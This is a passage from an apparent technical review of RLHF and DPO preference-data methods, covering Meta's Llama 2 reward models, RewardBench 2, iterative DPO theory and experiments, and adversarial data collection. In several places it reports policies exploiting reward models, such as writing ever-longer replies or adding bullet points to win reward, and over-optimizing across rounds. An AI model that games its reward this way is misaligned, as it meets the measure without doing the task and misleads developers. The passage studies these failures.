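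On the safety task, labelers wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe replies but chose the better reply, which gave the reward model more direct guidance than Anthropic's procedure. But both replies were unsafe in 35% of the safety data, so even the chosen reply was a poor example in those cases.

Like Anthropic, Meta wanted its reward models to keep up with the policy, so it gathered comparisons of the latest versions before each new round of training. It trained five successive RLHF versions, and much else changed along the way:

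- The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, as Meta added labelers and they became faster.
- Labelers began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones.
- The average example, including the conversation before the replies, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.
- The first versions trained only on the replies that the reward model scored highest. From the fifth version, Meta added reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm in most of the RLHF work described so far.

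The third version trained only on the best replies from the second, and it became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best replies from all earlier versions and says this fixed the problem, but it gives no figures. So new outputs can't always replace old ones. Anthropic kept its old comparisons in every round, but Meta's problem was with the examples used to train the policy, not with comparisons.

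These changes happened at the same time, and Meta did not train a version on a single early batch for comparison. Llama 2 shows that weekly collection can work at large scale, but not how much better it is than a fixed dataset.

### Tracking the reward models at Meta

Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch and pooled them into one test set for helpfulness and one for safety. The final helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on the helpfulness set, and the safety reward model scored 64.5% on the safety set. Accuracy depended heavily on how strongly labelers had preferred their choice:

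| Labelers' rating of their choice | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

As the policies improved, the share of near-ties rose sharply, which alone would lower the reward model's average accuracy. The helpfulness reward model would be about 66% accurate on a batch split evenly among the four preference ratings, but about 62% accurate if the shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the strongest preference to the weakest.

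Pooling avoids comparing scores from different weeks, but the pooled average hides differences between weeks. A reward model could improve on the early pairs while getting worse on the latest ones, which matter most for the next policy. The average also gives every batch about the same weight, although the last batch contained about 45 times as many comparisons as the first.

The same helpfulness reward model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 63.2% on Meta's. It had trained on all of Meta's helpfulness data but only a sample of the public data, so its training mix doesn't easily explain the gap, and Meta's comparisons were probably harder.

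Besides measuring accuracy, Meta scored the policies with a second reward model trained on public data, and the two reward models' scores did not diverge. At each round it included both the old and new policies in the next labeling batch, so it could also use the new comparisons to check whether the policy had improved. For major versions, people compared the assistant with its competitors on about 4,000 prompts, with three judges for each. The largest Llama 2 model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, so the result covers only part of what people use such assistants for.

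### Public preference data

Most developers can't pay for a million comparisons, and many use public datasets. Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness data and argued that companies should share data of this kind. By 2023, Meta could combine its own comparisons with several public sources:

| Public dataset | Comparisons | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | Replies from Anthropic's models |
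| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | Replies from Anthropic's models |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | Summaries |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | Answers from a model that could search the web |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | Answers that people had posted online |
| Stanford SHP | 74,882 | Comments that people had posted online |

Researchers were still using public data of this kind in 2026. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a newer set of human preferences, and other public collections of preference pairs. They used the existing human judgments and then had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, write new explanations of the preferred choices.

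A public dataset is also fixed, so someone who trains on Anthropic's comparisons in 2026 is using people's judgments of replies from 2022. Meta found that public data did not hurt its reward models and kept it in the training mixture alongside new comparisons of replies from its own policies, hoping the extra variety would make the reward models harder to exploit.

### Whether a fixed test predicts training results

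Meta argues that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better assistant. If so, developers could use a fixed test to choose a reward model, without training a policy against each candidate.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built from 1,865 prompts. Most came from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in other tests. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct reply out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Which reply counts as correct depends mainly on checks of facts, mathematics and instruction-following, not on people's overall preferences.

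RewardBench 2 scores predicted well how good a reward model was at choosing among finished replies. Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 replies to each prompt in several standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best reply. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies it picked.

The result was different when 17 reward models were used to train policies from the same starting model with PPO. The lowest-scoring reward models produced weaker policies, but suitably matched reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good, so choosing the highest-scoring one would have brought little benefit. These policies averaged around 60 on nine tasks, compared with 54.1 for the starting model.

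Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or had trained on a different kind of prompt. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. A reward model can be good in general but poorly suited to the outputs and prompts of one training run, which resembles the problem Anthropic and Meta tried to solve with new rounds. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for good results. They advise developers to copy the method behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

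Their measure of success may also hide failures, because for each reward model they reported the best policy from any point in training and across several settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would still get a good result. The nine tasks were automatic tests, so they don't show whether people would have preferred the policies.

Other studies found similar limits. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three tests of how well reward models predict individual users' preferences. Scores on the best test had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with results after PPO, and the correlations for the other two were 0.14 or below.

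Some reward models can be exploited in ways that a fixed test doesn't reveal. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the policy wrote longer and longer replies when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while reply length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Scores on the first RewardBench generally correlated with reward-model quality, but a higher score did not always mean a better policy.

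Lai and colleagues found a more extreme case with two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a reply. The reward models' scores on three fixed tests differed by less than one percentage point. When the researchers trained the same policy against each one, the reward rose steadily both times. The policy kept improving on independent tests with one reward model, but its performance collapsed with the other.

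They think the reasons behind the choices explain the difference. On a version of RewardBench 2 with two replies per question, the worse reward model gave an unsound reason for 36.7% of its correct choices, compared with 20.1% for the better one. For example, a reward model might choose the right reply for its bullet points when the reply was actually better because it was sympathetic. A policy can then earn a high reward by adding bullet points. But the comparison involved only two reward models, and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged their reasons. The better reward model also belonged to the same family as the policy, which may partly explain the difference, since a match between models mattered in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

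## Fixed and refreshed preference data in direct preference optimization

Anthropic and Meta kept training new reward models as comparisons came in, and trained the policy against them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy doesn't have to generate anything during training, so DPO works on a stored dataset. In a later, refreshed version, the policy generates new pairs of outputs in each round. Because both versions can use the same loss, comparing them is a convenient way to study whether new outputs help. Researchers have learned less from them about new human judgments, because a model judged the new outputs in the studies below.

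### A loss that needs only stored pairs

DPO starts from the quantity that RLHF maximizes, which is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. The policy that maximizes it has a known form:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible output, so nobody can compute it for text. Solving the equation for the reward gives

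r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for two outputs with the same input, so it cancels, and the formula for the labeler's choice then contains only the policy and the starting model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]))

DPO trains the policy to lower the average of −log P(the labeler's choice wins) over the stored pairs, the same loss developers use to train a reward model. In effect, the policy is its own reward model, and an output's implicit reward depends on how much more probable the policy has made it since DPO training began.

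Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers in a pair are 100 tokens long. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so P is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training makes each token of the preferred answer 5% more probable and each token of the other answer 5% less probable, the difference in square brackets is about 10. P is then 73% and the loss is 0.31. A pair's effect on the policy is proportional to 1 − P, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly and confidently change it very little.

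Each DPO training step needs only the probabilities that two models give to two stored answers. DPO on a fixed dataset therefore combines old outputs with old human judgments, whereas RLHF with a fixed dataset still uses fresh outputs. Training on the stored pairs can also make a bad output outside those pairs more probable, and the DPO loss contains no term that would correct this.

### Writing new pairs in each round

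The refreshed version, usually called online or iterative DPO, repeats a cycle. The current policy generates two or more answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better one (or the best and the worst), and DPO on these new pairs produces the next policy. Developers could use human judges, which would make this batched collection.

Developers who refresh the preference data also have to decide which model to use as the reference, π₀, in later rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping the original starting model. If each round measures drift from the previous policy instead, the same reward changes the policy again every time. Suppose the ideal policy would double the original odds of answer A over answer B. After five perfect rounds, the odds would be 32 times their original value. The policy then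 gets a high reward but loses the variety that the drift penalty is supposed to protect.

Kim and colleagues saw a mild version of this with REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward and measures drift from the previous policy. REBEL's win rate on a chat test peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With a correction for the accumulated change, the win rate was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

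### Coverage

Theorists explain the benefit of new pairs through coverage, which also appeared in the error bound for OPRIDE, the method that chose questions about recorded behavior. For a policy that writes text, its simplest form is the largest ratio, over all outputs, between the target policy's probability and the data source's:

C = max over y of π\*(y|x) / μ(y|x)

where μ is the source. A value of 1 is ideal, and larger values are worse.

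If the target policy shows a behavior once in 100 outputs and the source shows it once in 100,000, the rates in the earlier example of a behavior too rare to label, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.00001 = 1,000. A developer would need a thousand times as many outputs from the source as from the target policy to see the behavior the same number of times. If a round of training raises the rate to 1 in 1,000, the ratio for the next round's data falls to 10.

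Kim and colleagues use a less demanding measure, which compares how much the numerical features of outputs vary under the target policy and under the source. Variation matters because comparing two outputs gives no information about a feature they share. For a feature that is either present or absent, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is how often it occurs. With the rates above, the ratio of variances is 990, close to the simple ratio.

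In other cases the two measures can differ greatly. One wording of an answer may be thousands of times less probable than another, but if both have the same features, a judgment of the common wording also applies to the rare one. The largest probability ratio is therefore only an upper limit on the feature-based measure. This may help explain why GPT-2's style policies did well with labels collected in advance, even though they drifted far from the original model. The original model's outputs probably already varied enough in how positive or descriptive they were.

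### How one round improves the next

In their main result, published in January 2026, Kim and colleagues follow coverage from round to round. Let d be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's, and let C(d) be the worst coverage of any policy within that distance. C(0) is 1, and C(d) is never more than exp(2d). After a round with n new comparisons, the theorem limits the new distance to roughly

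d_new² = c × C(d_old) / n

where c stands for constants and slowly changing factors. A shorter distance guarantees better coverage, which makes the next round's comparisons more informative and reduces the distance further. The table shows this for a starting distance of 3 and c/n = 0.01, with exp(2d) as the value of C(d).

| Round | Distance before | Coverage of the new pairs, at worst | Distance after, at most |
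|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

If all five rounds' comparisons came from the starting policy in one batch, the same formula would give a distance of 0.90. But with fewer than half as many comparisons per round, the formula would not guarantee any progress in the first round. Collecting new pairs also doesn't stop poor coverage from limiting the first round, because the first batch has to come from the starting policy either way.

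A learner with only the starting policy's outputs needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to get within a distance ε of the target. Refreshed DPO needs on the order of the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε), where R is the greatest distance at which the target can lie. Ignoring constants, if R = 3, ε = 0.1 and C = 400, learning from the fixed dataset takes 40,000 comparisons and refreshed DPO takes about 1,400. If C is 10 instead, they take 1,000 and 900, so refreshing the pairs makes little difference when the starting policy covers the target well.

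The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.
- The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the class of policies includes the target.
- The target policy's own outputs vary in every feature.
- Coverage worsens with distance in a fairly regular way.

A language model's internal features change during training, so the theorem can't be used to predict how many rounds a real model needs. The figure for fixed data is also a worst case for pairs from the starting policy. A stored dataset from another source may have much better or much worse coverage.

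The first assumption matters most for human feedback. It requires every new pair to be judged according to the true preferences. If a reward model judges the pairs, the policy instead converges on the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. The theorem therefore supports collecting human judgments of new outputs, but it doesn't guarantee that new outputs will help when the judgments come from an imperfect model.

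Kim and colleagues also show that carefully chosen fixed data could replace most of the rounds. Half of the pairs come from the current policy. The other half come from a set that the developer designs in advance so that no possible answer's quality remains very uncertain. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on coverage. But designing the set requires a calculation over all possible answers to each prompt, which isn't practical for open-ended text.

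### Early comparisons and a test over five rounds

Researchers had found an advantage for refreshed pairs before this explanation was available. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2 models and had a language model judge new pairs during DPO training. In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the data, the optimization, the loss or the size of the models could explain the advantage.

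Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with public models. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The refreshed version wrote two new summaries of every post in each of five rounds, while the fixed version trained on the first round's pairs five times. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, compared each version's summaries with the starting model's. Averaged over five runs, the refreshed version improved greatly, while the fixed one stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

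The two versions had the same number of training steps, but the refreshed version received five times as many different pairs and judgments. A third version, trained on five rounds' worth of pairs from the starting model, would have separated the benefit of newer outputs from the benefit of more data. The extra judgments cost little with a reward model as the judge, but with human judges the refreshed version's judgments would cost five times as much as the fixed version's.

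Kim and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, again with a reward model as the judge. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Fixed pairs, three passes | 41.3% |
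| Refreshed pairs, round 1 | 39.8% |
| Refreshed pairs, round 2 | 43.2% |
| Refreshed pairs, round 3 | 45.4% |

Fixed pairs produced about 70% of the total gain. Refreshing the pairs improved the quality that the judges measured, but not the model's general ability. On six tests of general ability, the final policies averaged 70.4 with fixed pairs and 70.2 with refreshed pairs.

### Pairs that the model writes once

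A fixed dataset can also consist of the model's own outputs, if it writes them all before training. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested this in several languages. For each of 20,000 prompts, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. The researchers then ran DPO once on these pairs.

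The researchers trained two models, EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B, and tested them on 32 datasets with known answers. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings, by at most 3.6 points. To test whether it mattered which model wrote the answers, they also trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points, and the researchers concluded that DPO needs the model's own outputs.

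Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. When they trained EuroLLM-9B on all seven languages together, it gained an average of 0.4 points with its own pairs and 0.2 points with aya-3B's. In Danish, it gained more with aya-3B's pairs (1.7 points) than with its own (1.1). Aya-3B is also a third of EuroLLM-9B's size and wrote its answers at a much lower randomness setting, so the source of the pairs wasn't the only difference. Low randomness makes 64 answers to the same prompt more alike, so the preferred and rejected answers differ less.

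Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also ran a test, only in Danish, in which EuroLLM-9B kept generating new answers during training and the same reward model scored them. With the stored pairs, the model improved by about 0.6 points and kept the gain. With refreshed pairs, it stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more. The researchers suggest that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases, since each round's outputs depended on the reward model's earlier scores. With stored pairs, the reward model scores only the starting model's answers.

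A simpler possible explanation is that the refreshed version had worse preferred answers to learn from. To save computing, it generated 16 answers per prompt instead of 64. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 16 only about 1.8. The researchers call their result suggestive because it covers one language and one method, but it does show that refreshing the outputs is not always an improvement.

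Stored data can also be better when they contain answers that the model couldn't write as well itself. Zhao and colleagues point out that outputs from other sources can demonstrate behavior that the model doesn't yet produce reliably. If a model almost never writes a correct proof, for example, a judge will rarely have one to choose. Pan and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, found that the quality of the preferred answer has the largest effect on DPO. Geng and colleagues (2025) instead emphasize the difference in quality between the two answers, and found that even pairs from weak models can produce strong gains. By either account, a developer with excellent stored answers could get worse results by replacing them with the model's own.

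### The contribution of a separate preference model

Besides new outputs, refreshed DPO usually adds a separate preference model, which developers train to judge those outputs. Ordinary DPO has no such model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that this model accounts for much of refreshed DPO's advantage.

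They argue that a separate preference model helps because it extracts preferences from the stored comparisons more reliably than ordinary DPO does. When it learns only from those comparisons, its judgments of new outputs contain no information about what people want that DPO lacks. The preference model adds a single output to the language model and learns one score per answer. DPO has to express the same preferences through the probability of every token in both answers, which gives it much more flexibility. In one test, a DPO model could memorize randomly flipped labels, while a separate preference model of the same size could not. The preference model was also better at identifying the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers.

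The DP3O method uses the preference model without generating new outputs. The preference model estimates the probability p̂ that the labeler's choice is better, and the policy then trains toward the target α + (1 − α)p̂ for that choice. If p̂ is 60% and α is 0.5, the target is 80%. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing the policy toward 100%, even though the two outputs were nearly tied.

For a controlled test, the researchers started from Anthropic's public conversations. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to relabel the pairs and to judge which policy did better. The policies and the preference model were 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each using a different third of the prompts and eight new answers per prompt. The preference model did not change between rounds, so all judgments of the new answers came from the stored data. The researchers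 repeated the test with some of the training labels flipped. The table gives the average win rate against the starting model's replies and the preferred replies in the dataset.

| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O on stored pairs | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO after round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
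| Iterative DPO after round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe its results as comparable to iterative DPO's, but DP3O was still 4.7 points behind, so iterative DPO's new outputs probably helped as well. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, and iterative DPO took 2.67 hours.

The results with flipped labels show how much training on refreshed outputs depends on the preference model that judges them. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO but not DP3O. With 45% flipped, it did far worse than either and declined each round. The preference model had learned little from such noisy labels, but iterative DPO treated that model's choices between new answers as certain. DP3O did better because its targets also included the preference model's uncertainty.

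New outputs therefore can't compensate for poor judgments, and more rounds with the same poor judge can make the policy worse. Kim and colleagues' theorem assumes that the judge is always right on average, so this problem can't arise there.

### Replacing human labels on stored pairs

A better judge can also improve training when the outputs stay the same. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small language model on part of a set of human comparisons. They then used it to judge the remaining stored pairs and trained a larger model on its choices. In one combination, the small model had 125 million parameters and the larger one had 1.3 billion.

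They gave each pair a weight based on the difference between its two scores from the small model:

weight = 2 × [1 / (1 + exp(−difference)) − 0.5]

A difference of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, and a difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, so near-ties hardly affect the policy. A policy trained this way with human labels for 20% of the data scored higher than one trained by ordinary DPO on all the human labels. Even without weights, training on only the 30% of pairs the small model was most confident about did better than training on the human labels.

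Human labels on this kind of data are noisy. The small model may have averaged out some of that noise, and it was probably most confident about pairs with a clear difference. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to new outputs could come from having a model relabel the data consistently.

The result doesn't show that people would prefer the policy trained on the small model's choices. Afzali and colleagues ran each version once and measured how often another reward model scored a policy's answers above a starting model's. The starting models differed too, because each had first trained on the answers its own judge preferred. A policy could also do well on this test because reward models share preferences that people don't have.

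### Over-optimization across repeated rounds

The remaining option is to update the judge along with the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated this with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote new pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared them in place of human labelers. These comparisons were used to train a smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most experiments, which was then used to train a 410-million-parameter policy. New outputs received new judgments, as they do when people label in batches. Most versions of the experiment were run eight times.

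The researchers set the drift penalty very low, which made over-optimization easy to see. In the first round, the policy's score from the large reward model collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, policies restarted from the original model kept positive scores at the same divergence, regardless of how the researchers had combined the data.

They compared three ways of using the earlier comparisons:

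| Comparisons used in the fourth round | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds together | 4,000 | Best |
| A sample from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| The latest round alone | 1,000 | Clearly better than the first round |

The last row holds the amount of data constant. A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons of a later policy's outputs was less prone to over-optimization than one trained on 1,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs. This version of the experiment had only four runs, but the result agrees with Anthropic's equal-size experiment with human labelers. The old comparisons were still valuable, so a developer who has the compute for the extra training should keep them.

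Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry over earlier reward models by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters, or using the lowest score any of them gave. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods did as well as pooling the comparisons. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each came close to pooling by the fourth round.

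The policy's starting point in each round mattered just as much. Restarting from the original model every round was the most reliable choice, and Anthropic did the same. When training continued from the latest policy, early over-optimization was hard to undo. After two rounds the policy's outputs had become less varied, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was learning from new comparisons. As a compromise, the researchers started each round from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final parameters. With this method the policy improved steadily on average, but runs that had strongly over-optimized did not recover.

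Correcting the reward model is therefore not always enough to correct the policy. If the policy has almost stopped producing good answers, there are few for the reward model to score highly. Restarting avoids this problem but discards any useful behavior the policy had learned that the new reward model can't teach again.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every version still over-optimized slightly after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues did not test DPO, so the same choices may not be best for it. The refreshed DPO that Kim and colleagues analyze trains only on the newest pairs, and in their theory the starting parameters don't matter because each round's loss has a single minimum. That isn't true of neural networks, so developers who use refreshed DPO may also benefit from pooling pairs across rounds and restarting.

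### Simulated labelers and human ones

In these five studies, no person judged new outputs during training, and every final comparison relied on models or automatic tests.

| Study | New outputs during training | What judged the training pairs | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | In every round | A reward model | Language models and automatic tests |
| Zhang, Basirat and Elliott | Only in the Danish test | A reward model | Language models and automatic tests |
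| Zhang, Zhou and Cai, controlled test | Only with iterative DPO | A preference model trained on stored labels | The reward model that made the stored labels |
| Wolf and colleagues | In every round | A large reward model | The same large reward model |
| Afzali and colleagues | None | A small language model | Another reward model |

Guo and colleagues also used a language model as the judge. The experiments can therefore show whether training on newer outputs improves a policy, but only Wolf and colleagues simulated a labeler who gives new information about the true preferences in each round.

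Their simulated labeler applies one fixed standard equally well to every policy's outputs. Human labelers are less consistent and may take shortcuts, as the labelers of GPT-2's summaries did when they rewarded copying. New rounds give a policy more opportunities to exploit such a shortcut. In a simulation where the same reward model both labels the data and judges the result, this exploitation can't show up as a failure, because whatever the labeler prefers is correct by definition. The benefit of later rounds could therefore be smaller with human labelers.

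It could also be larger, because a person who sees a new kind of output can notice a problem that a reward model trained on older comparisons would miss. So the failure of refreshed pairs in the Danish test is not evidence that new human judgments would have failed.

Model judges can disagree enough to change a conclusion. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott had two language models compare aya-3B's answers before and after DPO on its own stored pairs. For Danish, one judge preferred the trained model 61.0% of the time and the other 49.3%. For English, the figures were 55.5% and 47.4%. The first judge was more accurate on a separate test of preferences, which is a reason to trust it more. But it came from the same Qwen family as the model underlying the reward model, so the two may have shared some biases. Without human ratings, the results don't show which judge was closer to human preferences.

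The refreshed DPO that developers could afford to run with human labelers also differs from the procedure in most of these experiments. The reward model in the CroCo experiments scored 1.28 million answers for each language. At one minute per answer, people would need more than 21,000 hours to do the same work. They could compare two answers per prompt instead of scoring 64, but then the preferred answer would usually be worse and the difference in quality between the two answers smaller.

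## Twenty rounds of people writing examples against a changing model

In the experiments so far, people or their stand-ins mostly judged a model's outputs. People can also write training examples while seeing a model's answers, a setup called a model in the loop. They usually try to write examples that the model gets wrong, and developers add these to its training data. Earlier studies of this method had mostly stopped after one to three rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran it for 20 rounds and compared it with ordinary data collection.

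The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a sentence follows from it. One passage says that Michael Faraday's father was the third of ten children and married Margaret Hastwell. It follows that Michael had at least nine uncles and aunts, but not that his own wife was named Margaret Hastwell. Because each sentence has a correct label, the researchers could count errors instead of asking people which answer they preferred.

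### Three groups of writers

Wallace and colleagues chose ten passages of science, biography, history and fiction, and had workers on Mechanical Turk write sentences about them. With so few passages, a model could improve quickly from one round to the next. The researchers wanted to imitate on a small scale what might happen if developers collected data this way for years.

The writers worked in three groups, and nobody could join more than one:

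| Group | What the writers saw | Sentences written | Sentences kept after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No model | 11,000 | 7,684 |
| Unchanging model | The same model's answers in every round | 11,000 | 7,102 |
| Updated model | Answers from a model retrained after every round | 11,000 | 6,911 |

Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, and a round took about a day. A worker wrote ten sentences about one passage. In the two groups with a model, the worker saw the model's answer after each sentence and earned a bonus for each wrong answer, as long as other workers later confirmed the writer's label without seeing it. If the first three checkers agreed, the researchers kept the sentence. If not, they asked two more people and kept it only when four of the five agreed.

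Both groups with a model started with RoBERTa-large, a language model that the researchers had trained on three large inference datasets. After each round, they trained the updated group's model further on everything that group had written so far.

All three groups supplied the same amount of new data in every round, at the same times of day. They differed only in whether the writers saw a model, whether that model changed, and whether writers earned a bonus for misleading it. The comparison therefore separates the benefit of seeing the latest model from the benefit of having more or newer data.

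### An early lead for ordinary data

After each round, the researchers trained new copies of the starting model on each group's data so far, using five random seeds, and tested them on examples that experts had written separately. Ordinary data gave the best model for the first four rounds, but the model's accuracy soon leveled off. The updated group's data kept helping for longer, and by round 20 it had produced the best model, at 84.4% accuracy. This model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate.

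Wallace and colleagues compared the final models with McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The updated group's model beat the ordinary group's (p < 0.01) and the unchanging group's (p < 0.05), and the unchanging group's model beat the ordinary group's (p < 0.05). The differences are therefore unlikely to come from the particular choice of test examples, but the test doesn't account for the choice of writers. The researchers ran the collection only once, with between 104 and 121 workers in each group, so one group could have had more inventive writers by chance.

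The researchers also trained ALBERT XXLarge, a newer model that no writer had worked against, on each group's data. Its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the group whose model stayed the same, and 85.8% with data from the group whose model was updated. Slightly more than half of the gain came from having people write against a model at all, and the rest came from updating it. Compared with ordinary data, the data written against the updated model reduced ALBERT's errors by 16% and RoBERTa's by 26%, so some of the benefit was probably specific to the model that the writers had been trying to mislead.

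Sentences written against a model cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, because workers took longer to write and check them. Four rounds with an updated model cost about as much as eight ordinary rounds, so on a small budget, ordinary writing is an even better choice than the results by round suggest. On a large budget, more ordinary data adds little once accuracy has leveled off, and Wallace and colleagues consider the updated model's data better value.

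### Longer and more varied sentences

To see why the data differed in usefulness, the researchers cut all three datasets to the same size and measured their sentences:

| Measure | Ordinary | Unchanging model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other sentence | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
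| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Complexity of sentence structure | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy of a model that never sees the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Sentences that follow, among those sharing over 90% of their words with the passage | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

Sentence structure grew steadily more complex over the rounds in the updated group but stayed about the same in the other two. Workers also misled the updated model less often as it improved, while their success against the unchanging model stayed roughly constant. Sentences written against the unchanging model resembled each other most, even though they contained more different words than the ordinary ones. This similarity may be because writers could keep using a trick that worked.

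The last two rows of the table concern patterns that let a model guess the label without understanding the passage. If writers tend to use certain words in false sentences, for example, a model can learn to look for those words. A model that saw only the sentences did worse on both groups written against a model than on the ordinary group, but part of that difference comes from the mix of labels. Always answering "doesn't follow" would be right for 58.5% of the ordinary group's sentences and 54.6% of the updated group's. The sentence-only model beat that guess by about 17 points on the ordinary group and 15 on the updated group, so these patterns were only slightly weaker in the updated group.

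The improvement is clearer for sentences that reuse the passage's words. In the ordinary group, these sentences followed from the passage 13 percentage points more often than sentences in general. In the updated group, the difference was only 2 points, so treating shared words as a sign that a sentence follows would help a model very little.

These measurements fit the researchers' explanation that small sets of varied, difficult examples are hard to learn from, but that models learn more from large ones. The researchers didn't test which of the differences mattered. Training on longer ordinary sentences, for example, would show whether length alone explained any of the gain.

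### Choosing a neutral test

The test set contained 1,000 examples, split equally between the two labels and among the ten passages. Three of the researchers wrote 680 of them, and five others who had published on related problems wrote 320. All eight wrote without a model in the loop. Fifteen workers then labeled each example, and the researchers removed the 21 that nine or fewer workers labeled correctly. Human accuracy, measured with five further labels per example, was 93.2%. The best model scored almost 9 points lower, even though it had trained on about 700 sentences about each passage.

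A held-out split from any one group would have favored the model trained on that group's data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) measured how large this effect can be in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. In a single round, they asked 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each writer to work against BERT or ELECTRA, two language models of the time, or without a model.

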